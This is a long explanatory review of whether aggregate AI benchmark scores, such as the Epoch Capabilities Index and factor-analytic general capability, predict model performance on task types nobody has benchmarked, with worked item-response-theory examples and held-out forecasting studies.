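# Whether aggregate capability scores predict how AI models perform on kinds of tasks nobody has benchmarked

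## What aggregate scores are and what it means to forecast an untested task

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on many AI models to compare them. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, whether the subject is mathematics, programming or general knowledge, so several organisations combine the results into one number per model, called an aggregate score. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) points out that rankings based on these scores now inform what companies buy and what regulators scrutinise. Buyers and regulators often care about work that no benchmark covers. An aggregate score is useful for that purpose only if models that score well on existing benchmarks also do well on kinds of tasks nobody has tested.

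### Benchmarks and how far they agree

Benchmarks differ considerably in their tasks and scoring. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, currently builds its headline index from nine benchmarks, each described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 hard questions with open answers, and a language model checks whether each answer matches the correct one. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 jobs that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer, and automatic tests decide whether it passes each one. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from simulated business projects that run over several weeks. Its graders partly compare two models' documents side by side, which yields an Elo rating like those used in chess.

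Scores on such different tests still tend to rise and fall together, and a correlation measures how closely. The most common version here is the rank correlation. It equals 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, computed it for every pair among 17 benchmarks (15 according to its notes on method) and found a median of 0.73. It then sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

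If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time. Going from 0.79 to 0.68 lowers that figure from about 80% to about 75%. A mathematics benchmark therefore predicts the order of models on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts their order on another mathematics benchmark. This is the best first reason to think an aggregate score might also predict how models perform in a category without any benchmarks.

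Other tables of scores show the same pattern. Zhu used results from Artificial Analysis, which tests all models under one set-up, and found that twelve benchmarks were all positively correlated with each other, with an average correlation of 0.79. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found averages of 0.56 and 0.73.

Epoch AI acknowledges that a benchmark whose results span many years will correlate with nearly anything. METR's time-horizon results, which measure how long a task AI models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), and two models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from others. Some pairs of benchmarks in Epoch's analysis also share as few as five models.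 The median of 0.73 probably overstates the agreement among the few current models a buyer would choose between, because a correlation falls when the cases compared differ little from one another, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

### From many columns to one dimension

The scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that preserves the most variance, the usual measure of how much the models differ. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that preserves the most of the remaining variance, and so on. If the benchmarks were unrelated, no single sum would preserve much more variance than the others.

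Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind Epoch's own index, and the first component captured about half the variance. Its most heavily weighted benchmarks all had positive weights between 0.19 and 0.30, so a better result on any of them raises a model's score on the component by a broadly similar amount. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. It was higher for models that were relatively strong at operating software and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, which explains the title.

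Zhu's first component was much larger, at 79.4% of the variance. Zhu rescaled each of twelve benchmarks to a variance of one, for a total of twelve, and the first component accounted for 9.53 of that. Zhu then compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The second component accounted for 0.91, less than the 1.57 that random data can produce, so only the first passed the test. Part of the gap between Epoch's half and Zhu's four fifths may come from the choice of benchmarks. Epoch included video, games and the use of a desktop computer, while Zhu left out the only benchmark that involved images. The first component's share depends on which tests are included, and a more varied set may well shrink it.

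Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it treats each score as the sum of a part shared across benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, and tries to recover only the shared part. Principal components also include each benchmark's quirks and noise. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and its loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark is linked to the factor, all exceeded 0.76. The data came from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu's did, so the two results are not fully independent.

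Researchers usually call this dimension the general capability factor. The name implies slightly more than the calculation shows, because researchers dispute why scores rise together. A single underlying ability would produce much the same table of scores as developers working on everything at once.

### Averages and fitted scales

The simplest aggregate is an average. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for example, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. An average is easy to follow, but the score depends on which tests it includes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), published in July. By September its listed score was 47, because the firm had added harder tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark on which the leading models scored too well to be told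 apart.

A fitted scale avoids this problem by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where students who took different exams need marks on a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only 1,324 scores were available, covering less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so a plain average over all 38 benchmarks would have been impossible.

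Their work underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It asks for at least four benchmark results before giving a model a general score. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Ho and colleagues concede that capability does not fully reduce to one number and say they assumed it does for simplicity. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI and still be very good in its own field.

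### Order, level and threshold

A forecast from an aggregate score can predict which of two models will do better (an order forecast), what score a model will get (a level forecast), or whether it will pass a given mark (a threshold forecast). *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026), which tests systems that predict models' multilingual performance, separates order forecasts from level forecasts because people in practice want to know both which of several models to pick and how high a model will score.

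The simplest forecast to make from aggregate scores is which of two models will do better. Epoch AI now expresses this as a probability. Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. But these odds concern general capability, and when overall scores are only a few points apart, either model may do better on a particular kind of work. Lee's earlier breakdown, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both models 53 on its index, yet Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 52%. Astra also scored six points higher on the index than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 45 Elo points lower on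 a test built from the work of 44 occupations.

A level forecast requires facts about the task as well as the model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which uses puzzles on coloured grids. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same ten-point increase in ECI raises the expected score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Because many models have taken both tests, Epoch can estimate each benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores half marks) and slope (how fast scores rise around that point). Neither quantity is available for a task that no model has tried.

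Threshold forecasts matter most for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. A threshold forecast would have been a prediction, made before anyone ran the cybersecurity tests, of whether Astra would meet that threshold. Such forecasts are easy when a model is far from the threshold but harder when it is close, because a small error in the expected level can make the forecast wrong.

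### Scoring a forecast

The standard check is a held-out test, in which a forecaster hides some results, predicts them from the rest, and compares the predictions with the actual results. For example, the forecaster might hide four imaginary models' percentage scores on one benchmark and then predict them.

| Model | Predicted | Actual | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 0 |
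| C | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 10 |

The mean absolute error is the average of the last column, 7.5 points. R² compares the forecast's squared errors with those from guessing the average score, 50, for every model. The squared errors add up to 300 for the forecast and 2,000 for guessing the average, so R² is 1 − 300/2,000, or 0.85. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, guessing the average gives 0, and a forecast worse than that has a negative R².

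The forecast in this example ranks the models correctly. If the pass mark is 75, though, it is wrong about D, the only model that passes. Without A and D, the mean absolute error improves to 5 points, but R² falls to 0.5 because the lazy forecaster does better when the models are close together. A forecast can therefore have a high R² across models of very different strength and still distinguish poorly between models of similar strength, so it helps to see both measures.

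Zhu's study ran a test of this kind on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. It hid some models' scores on one of these benchmarks at a time, then predicted them from each model's average on the other eleven benchmarks. R² was 0.771, and the typical error (a root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight) was 0.474 standard deviations. That is a good result, although release timing and scale, without any benchmark scores, gave an R² of 0.459.

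Some impressive figures in this literature measure how well one dimension summarises known results rather than how well it predicts held-out ones. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 between predicted and actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 0.81 on those with more than 40, but they had fitted their scale to those same scores. The ECI's rank correlations with its component benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Epoch AI notes that this is expected, since the benchmarks are inputs to the index.

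### New questions, new models and new task types

Even proper held-out tests vary widely in how novel their tasks are. The least novel are new questions from a known benchmark. For instance, Artificial Analysis runs models on 657 private tasks from AutomationBench, which tests office workflows across simulated business software. Someone who knew a model's score on other AutomationBench tasks would hardly need an aggregate score to predict how it would do on these. The main risks to that prediction would be chance and the possibility that the developer had trained the model on the published tasks.

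A second case is forecasting how a new model will do on a task that other models have already taken. Most published tests cover this case or the case of new questions. Zhu's test is an example of this second case, because its prediction formula was fitted to models whose scores on the target benchmark were known. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) describes another, in which researchers gave their system between one and fifteen of a new model's scores and had it predict the others, using a table of earlier models' results. With fifteen scores, the system's error was 15% lower than a standard statistical method's on one sparse table and 23% lower on another.

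*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) shows how much such forecasts depend on data from earlier models. It predicted scores on four tests of image understanding from scores on other benchmarks, and varied the number of models available to learn from. With only one, the formula can do little more than predict the same score for every other model, and the mean absolute error was between 0.11 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the test. With the largest number tried, 64 or 128, the error was between 0.04 and 0.10.

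When no model has attempted a type of task, a forecast has zero examples of that task to draw on. Only this case bears on whether aggregate scores are informative about unbenchmarked work. Zhu comes closest to it, suggesting that withholding all four work-like benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but the study did not run that test. Withholding only one leaves three similar benchmarks available for the forecast.

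With no earlier results on a task, an aggregate score by itself supports only the forecast that the model with the higher score should do better. Predicting how well each model will do also requires a guess at how hard the task will be, and people seem to be bad at that. In a pilot for *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each predicted 20 benchmark scores from written descriptions of the tests. Their mean absolute error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average every time. The pilot was small, and it used existing benchmarks rather than a truly untested kind of task.

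## How a capability score becomes a predicted result

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index has three unknowns, one describing the AI model and two describing the benchmark. Once all three are known, the formula converts the model's capability score into an expected percentage score on the benchmark.

### The formula

Ho and colleagues began with a simple assumption. A model's score on a benchmark stays at zero while the benchmark is far too hard, then increases roughly in line with capability, and levels off at 100% once the benchmark is too easy. An S-shaped curve approximates this with the corners smoothed:

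score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the expected score is 50%. Capability and difficulty share one scale. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where players and puzzles can both have Elo ratings.

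The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of them, so scores rise steeply over a narrow range of capability. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a gentler curve. For example, Epoch AI estimates a steeper curve for ARC-AGI than for WeirdML.

### Fitting the curve to the scores

The data came from Epoch AI's benchmark database. Epoch ran some of the tests itself under a consistent set-up and collected the other results from outside sources, which often used different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The remaining 179 models had an average of about seven scores each. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if results from other models link their benchmarks.

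The fitting method is ordinary least squares. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. It also applies a small penalty to large values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out the quantity to minimise, for M models and B benchmarks:

Σ(predicted − observed)² + [0.1/(M + 2B − 2)] × (Σα_b² + ΣD_b² + ΣC_m²)

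The scores cannot determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Every other value is relative to it. This leaves 253 numbers to estimate: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two they fixed.

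The choice of anchor is a convention, and changing it made little difference to their estimates. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, fixes GPQA Diamond in the same way. Epoch AI no longer uses an anchor benchmark. It requires the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to multiply to one, then rescales the results so that its two reference models score 130 and 150. It has also replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope.

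### How good the fit is

Ho and colleagues calculated their average R² figures of 0.71 and 0.81 on scores already used in the fit. They also ran a ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out a tenth of the data at a time. This gave an R² of 0.86 and a mean squared error of 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

Hidden scores appear easier to predict than known ones, probably because the figures measure different things. The 0.71 and 0.81 are averages of how well the formula separates models within each benchmark, while the 0.86 appears to pool all the benchmarks. A pooled figure also rises when the formula correctly predicts higher scores on a school mathematics test than on a research-level one. The formula can do that because other models' scores on both tests were still in the data. It would have no such scores for a new type of task.

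Individual models can also score well above or below the curve. Epoch AI has published models' ECIs alongside their scores on a mock version of an American school mathematics contest. Six of the models listed have an ECI between 136.2 and 136.5, so the formula predicts almost identical results for them. Their actual scores range from 22%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, to 51%, for a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on its reasoning model's output. Epoch plots a 90% band around its expected scores but warns that the band covers uncertainty about the average, and that single models can fall outside it.

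Developers may also inflate their models' capability scores by tuning the models to the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues compared capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading laboratories had reported with those estimated from benchmarks the laboratories had not reported. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the difference were real, it would still matter for a level forecast, because on a benchmark with a slope of 4, an extra 0.12 units raises an expected score of 50% to 62%.

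*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the data determine only the order of the models on the ECI, and that the distances between them come from assuming every benchmark has the same S-shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Ho and colleagues' results lend this some support. They tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it did just as well in cross-validation, with an R² of 0.87. The choice hardly matters for benchmarks with plenty of mid-range scores, but it matters more for very hard tasks, because the S-curve predicts a few successes where the straight line predicts none.

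### The same formula in educational testing

Item response theory uses this formula for single test questions, or items. In its simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, the chance that a student answers correctly depends only on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a slope for each question, called its discrimination. Ho and colleagues' formula is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in place of a question and an average score in place of a probability.

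The fit uses whole benchmarks because results on individual questions are often unavailable. This brings in much more data, but it makes the answer depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would give its questions double weight, even though the models and questions had not changed.

In both versions, difficulty is estimated from the results of whoever took the test. Hernández-Orallo (2026) concludes in *Artificiality's First Exam* that the method cannot predict performance on items left out of the estimation, whether for the ECI or for exams. Exam boards have long faced this limitation. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) calls it a "cold start problem" because a new question has no record of answers and can't be used in adaptive tests until the board has paid to try it out on large numbers of students.

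### Forecasting a benchmark nobody has run

A hypothetical benchmark shows how much the missing values matter. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.97. Suppose the new benchmark has a slope of 4, or roughly 0.17 on the current ECI scale. That is realistic, since WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 on the ECI scale and ARC-AGI has 0.21.

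If the difficulty is 2.3, GPT-5's expected score is σ(4 × 0.35) = σ(1.4), or about 80%. Claude's is σ(4 × −0.33) = σ(−1.32), or about 21%. Other values give very different forecasts:

| Difficulty | Slope | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 4 | 97% | 66% |
| 2.3 | 4 | 80% | 21% |
| 3.2 | 4 | 10% | 1% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 59% | 42% |

Before anyone runs the benchmark, a forecaster might only be able to say that its difficulty lies between 1.8 and 3.2. That range is not absurdly wide, since it equals about two and a half years of progress at the rate in Ho and colleagues' data, where the leading models' capability grew by about 0.55 units a year. Yet GPT-5's predicted score falls from 97% at the easy end of the range to 10% at the hard end. Forecasting only whether GPT-5 passes doesn't help, because with a pass mark of 50% it passes whenever the difficulty is below 2.65, which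 is inside the range.

GPT-5 comes first in every row because the curve always slopes upwards. So for a task that no model has attempted, the capability score predicts which model will do better, but not how well either will do or how large the gap will be. GPT-5's lead is 59 points in one row and 9 in another. If the difficulty were 4, both models would score below 1%, and a test of ordinary length could easily fail to show a difference between them.

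### When the order fails

Giving each model a single capability score means the predicted ranking of models is the same on every task. Suppose model X has an ability of 2.6 with text and 1.8 with images, while model Y has 2.0 and 2.2. X has the higher average, but Y should do better on a task that depends mainly on images. The ranking from the aggregate score holds only if the new task draws on the same mix of abilities as the benchmarks behind the score.

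Real scores contain such reversals. Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken, while several Claude models did worse. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the coding advantage had persisted across most generations of Claude. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that a fit with one ability per model cannot by itself show whether that ability is a blend of several. The evidence has to come from the residuals, the gaps between predicted and actual scores, which don't exist for a task nobody has benchmarked.

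Item response theory does have a version with several abilities. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, describe each model by a list of abilities u and each question by a matching list of characteristics q. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(a_i + u_i1 q_j1 + u_i2 q_j2 + …)

where a_i is the model's baseline rate of success. A model does well when it is strong in whatever the question calls for. The neat part is that q comes from the question's text. A language model converts the text into a string of numbers, and a small neural network learns to turn those into characteristics. In principle this deals with the missing difficulty too, since the network can process a question that nobody has answered.

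The tests covered 11 types of task, including factual questions and mathematics. The method was trained on one type and used to predict results on another. Success was measured by AUC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The method could often still predict which models would get a given question right, though how well depended heavily on the pair of task types. AUC fell much closer to 0.5 when the method had to predict which questions a given model would get right.

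The ranking of models thus carried over to new task types better than the difficulty of questions did, as the invented benchmark would suggest. Shang and colleagues summarise each set of AUCs by its 90th percentile, so the AUC for a typical question or model would be lower. Difficulty transferred weakly even with this favourable summary.

### Estimating difficulty

In theory, one could work out a task's difficulty from the task itself. Hernández-Orallo does this for sequence puzzles, in which the model must find the rule behind a series of terms and continue it. The difficulty is the length of the shortest description of the rule that a small language model can follow, plus a term for how long the model takes to carry it out. Twelve models tended to do worse on puzzles that were harder by this measure, with a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. But the method requires knowing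 the solution and measuring its length, which is not possible for most work. For ordinary benchmark tasks, estimates from a task's features are much weaker. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), the best combination of features reached a rank correlation of only 0.40 with actual difficulty when similar tasks were available to learn from. A task's length alone gave about 0.1, whether or not the benchmark was familiar.

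The dependable way to find a task's difficulty D and slope α is to run some models on it. In principle, two models with different known capabilities are enough. The log-odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal α(C − D), which is a straight line in capability C, and two points determine a line.

Suppose OpenAI's o1, with a capability of 2.28, scores 48% on the invented benchmark, and GPT-4o, with 1.77, scores 11%. Their log-odds are −0.08 and −2.09. Dividing the difference in log-odds by the difference in capability gives a slope of 2.01/0.51, or about 3.9. The line reaches zero, which corresponds to a score of 50%, at a capability of 2.30. It then predicts that GPT-5, which has not been tested on the benchmark, would score 80%. Testing the other two models has replaced a forecast of "somewhere between 10% and 97%" with a useful one, provided that all three models lie close to the curve.

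This works only if the scores aren't close to 0% or 100%. Suppose instead that the benchmark has 200 questions and that the only models available are GPT-4o and the slightly weaker Claude 3 Opus, with a capability of 1.67. GPT-4o gets four questions right and Claude gets two. The same calculation puts the difficulty at 2.32 and predicts 91% for GPT-5. If GPT-4o had got just one fewer question right, the difficulty would be 2.79 and the prediction would be 36%, a drop of 55 points.

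New benchmarks often produce scores near zero because people tend to design them to be hard for current models. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. The curve is so flat near zero that a large change in difficulty barely changes the predicted score. With a slope of 4, the predicted score for GPT-5 is 0.5% at a difficulty of 4 and 0.01% at a difficulty of 5. Scores near zero therefore rule out a low difficulty but not a very high one. If every score is exactly zero, increasing the difficulty always improves the fit a little, and only the penalty on large values limits the estimate. Overestimating the difficulty makes the forecast for the next, stronger model too low, which is more dangerous than a forecast that is too high when the benchmark measures something harmful.

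A good trial run therefore needs models of varied strength, including some that get a fair share of the tasks right. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes varied capability a condition for estimating difficulty accurately. Similarly, Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

More models also help, because each has different strengths and weaknesses. Exam boards can test a question on thousands of students, but *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that AI evaluators have only tens or hundreds of distinct models, which makes their estimates for single questions much less precise. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, adapted the ECI's method to runs by thirteen agents. To get more information from failed runs, it recorded how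 far each run fell short of a human solution as well as whether it passed. This was enough to establish that the strongest agent could manage a task of median difficulty about half the time, but the difficulty of each task remained too uncertain to rank them.

Epoch AI faced this problem across a whole field when it built a separate index for cybersecurity. For mathematics and software engineering, it could keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities, using their scores in each field. But the general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so it had hardly any difficulties or slopes to reuse. Epoch AI had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, with models' results on them, and refit the whole scale.

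## What happens when known benchmarks are held out

Researchers have repeatedly tested benchmark forecasts by hiding results they already had. The forecasts are often accurate, with typical errors of five to seven percentage points. In nearly all of these tests, though, the forecasters already had other models' scores on the hidden benchmark, so they knew roughly how hard it was.

### Predicting a new model's scores

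Researchers usually use older models' results to estimate how scores on different benchmarks relate, then predict the rest of a new model's scores from a few of them.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, predicted the performance of strong models from the results of weaker ones. Three components covered about 97% of the variance in standard benchmark scores among 77 open models. From components like these, they fitted S-shaped curves to harder tests, including AgentBench, where a model has to act over many rounds. They held out the top 10% of models on AgentBench, including GPT-4, and predicted their results closely from the weaker ones. In May 2024 they also published predictions for models that did not yet exist, and that September they checked those predictions against 20 new models. Owen had earlier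 extrapolated benchmark scores from the computing power used in training, but Ruan and colleagues found that this gave clearly worse predictions than other benchmark scores did.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They built a dataset called WILD, in which 65 models answered the same 109,564 questions. The questions came from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, law, chemistry, programming and reading comprehension.

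The test used 20 random splits of the models. Each split set aside ten models as new releases and used the other 55 to estimate the difficulty and slope of every question. The system asked each new model questions from 16 tasks, choosing each question based on the answers so far, and then predicted the model's accuracy on 112 other tasks. The mean absolute error was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128.

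Some of that error is unavoidable because Krumdick and colleagues measured accuracy on 128 questions per task. With that many questions, a model with a true success rate of 50% will score about 3.5 points above or below 50% on average, just by chance. The system's predictions were therefore closer to the models' true success rates than the 7-point error suggests.

The tasks in WILD are mostly short and have clear right answers, and Krumdick and colleagues point out that longer work may need abilities their questions barely test. They also left reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) out of the main analysis because these cost more to run and have more settings. In a small follow-up, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight tasks and used the results to predict how it would do on eight others. The predictions did not get noticeably worse when the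 model reasoned at length. This is encouraging, but the follow-up covered only one model and familiar tasks such as school mathematics and medical exam questions.

Forecasts also work on messier data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three quarters of the table empty. When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, their method predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. In a stricter test, they predicted scores for each of 27 models using only models released before it. The median error fell to 4.8 points when they included five of the new model's own scores, and to 2.6 points when they included ten.

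The figure for ten revealed scores makes the predictions look more accurate than they were, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. A model needed only 21 known scores to be included, and for a model with exactly 21, ten of the "predictions" were scores the system had already been given.

### One number or several

An aggregate score assumes that one ability is enough. Krumdick and colleagues compared that assumption with a formula that adds specialised abilities to a general one:

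P(correct) = σ(α(g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + … − δ))

g is the model's general ability, the θs are its specialised abilities, and the ks are the question's weights on each of them. As before, δ is the question's difficulty and α is its slope. Without the θs, this is the ordinary formula with one ability per model.

After 16 questions, the version with one ability and the version with several did about equally well. After 128, the version with several had a lower error on every task, especially competition mathematics. This makes sense because a handful of answers can show roughly how strong a model is but not where its strengths lie. A single number also suits a specialist less well than an all-rounder. The hardest model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist, and the extra abilities helped a great deal there even after 16 questions.

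Zhu made a similar comparison on current models, using four benchmarks that resemble paid work. GDPval compares professional documents side by side, Terminal-Bench v2.1 uses command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking require a model to use software tools while dealing with a simulated customer. The data covered 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort.

The plain average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Replacing the average with three factors raised this to 81% and reduced the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. The improvement was clear on three of the four benchmarks, but on τ²-Bench it could have been due to chance.

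The extra factors do not seem to capture an ability specific to paid work. On average, they improved predictions slightly more for the eight other benchmarks than for the four work-like ones, which did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Models apparently differ in a few ways that an average score does not capture, and those differences matter a little for almost every benchmark.

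Even this small gain depends on the type of formula. Zhu's main results come from ridge regression, which predicts using a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that group models by whether they fall above or below certain cut-offs. With these methods, three factors predicted worse than the average on all four benchmarks, and the random forest's squared error roughly doubled. Zhu trusts the linear methods more because their errors were lower to begin with, but 96 configurations is a small sample for settling the matter.

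### Why the first factor alone predicts so badly

The first of Zhu's three factors, used alone, explained only 11% of the variance in the hidden scores, far less than the average did. Zhu does not explain the gap, but it probably results from how the study calculates factor scores, so the result may be weaker evidence against aggregate scores than it seems.

Zhu allowed the three factors to correlate, and they correlate strongly, since models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. For the prediction test, Zhu used factor scores that in effect keep only the part of each factor that the other two cannot account for. All three factors reflect general strength, so each score leaves most of it out.

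A made-up example with two factors shows how much this can matter. Suppose that f₁ and f₂ each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The first score is then

(f₁ − 0.8f₂) / 0.36

A model that is two standard deviations above average on both factors gets a score of 1.1. A model that is one standard deviation above average on the first factor and average on the second gets 2.8, even though it is much weaker overall. In this example, the first score alone accounts for about 9% of the variance in what the two factors share, while the two scores together account for 89%.

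Ridge regression can add Zhu's three scores back together to recover the general capability they share. This is harder to do with methods that split on one score at a time, which may be partly why they did so badly with three factors. So the 11% is probably a result of the method used, and the 77% better reflects how well general capability predicts performance.

### Controlling for general ability and model family

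Two tests can correlate just because both reflect general ability. Forecasts can also look more accurate than they are when close relatives of the hidden model remain in the data. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tried to address both problems. They ran 23 open models from six families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four well-known common-sense benchmarks. They then checked whether the results predicted performance on eight other tasks that should involve common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a character mistakenly believes.

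The rankings carried over poorly. The average model moved about six places out of 23 between a commonsense benchmark and one of the other tasks, compared with just under eight if the models had been shuffled at random.

Gevers and Daelemans then controlled for model size, model family and scores on three benchmarks covering grammar, science, and mathematics and logic. None of the remaining correlations was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But they could have missed a real relationship, because 23 models are few for so many controls.

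They also held out one family at a time, fitted a formula to the other five, and predicted the missing family's results. For the task about mistaken beliefs, a formula using model size and the three control benchmarks had an R² of −0.28, which is worse than guessing the average. Adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, a test of whether physical events are plausible, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. For sarcasm and for a test of reading emotions, every version of the formula did worse than guessing the average.

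These results are weaker evidence against aggregate scores than they first appear. Some tasks had very few questions. The emotion test had only 31, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. The three control benchmarks are also a limited measure of general ability, particularly since the science and mathematics questions are probably too hard for the smaller models. A broader aggregate might have predicted performance better.

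Gevers and Daelemans grouped the tests by the kind of reasoning they seemed to need, such as social or physical reasoning. Overall, pairs of tests from the same group correlated less than pairs from different groups. This result casts doubt on forecasting performance on a new task from the benchmark with the most similar label.

### What earlier models contribute

In every test so far, the forecaster had other models' results on the target task. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, 55 training models had already answered questions from the 112 tasks described as unseen, which were new only to the ten test models. The system used the training models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty and slope, then used those estimates to choose questions for a new model. Zhu's formula for predicting GDPval came from about 77 configurations with known GDPval scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept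 a benchmark only if at least eight models had a score on it. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used 11 tables of results and predicted a new model's scores from correlations among models that evaluators had already tested.

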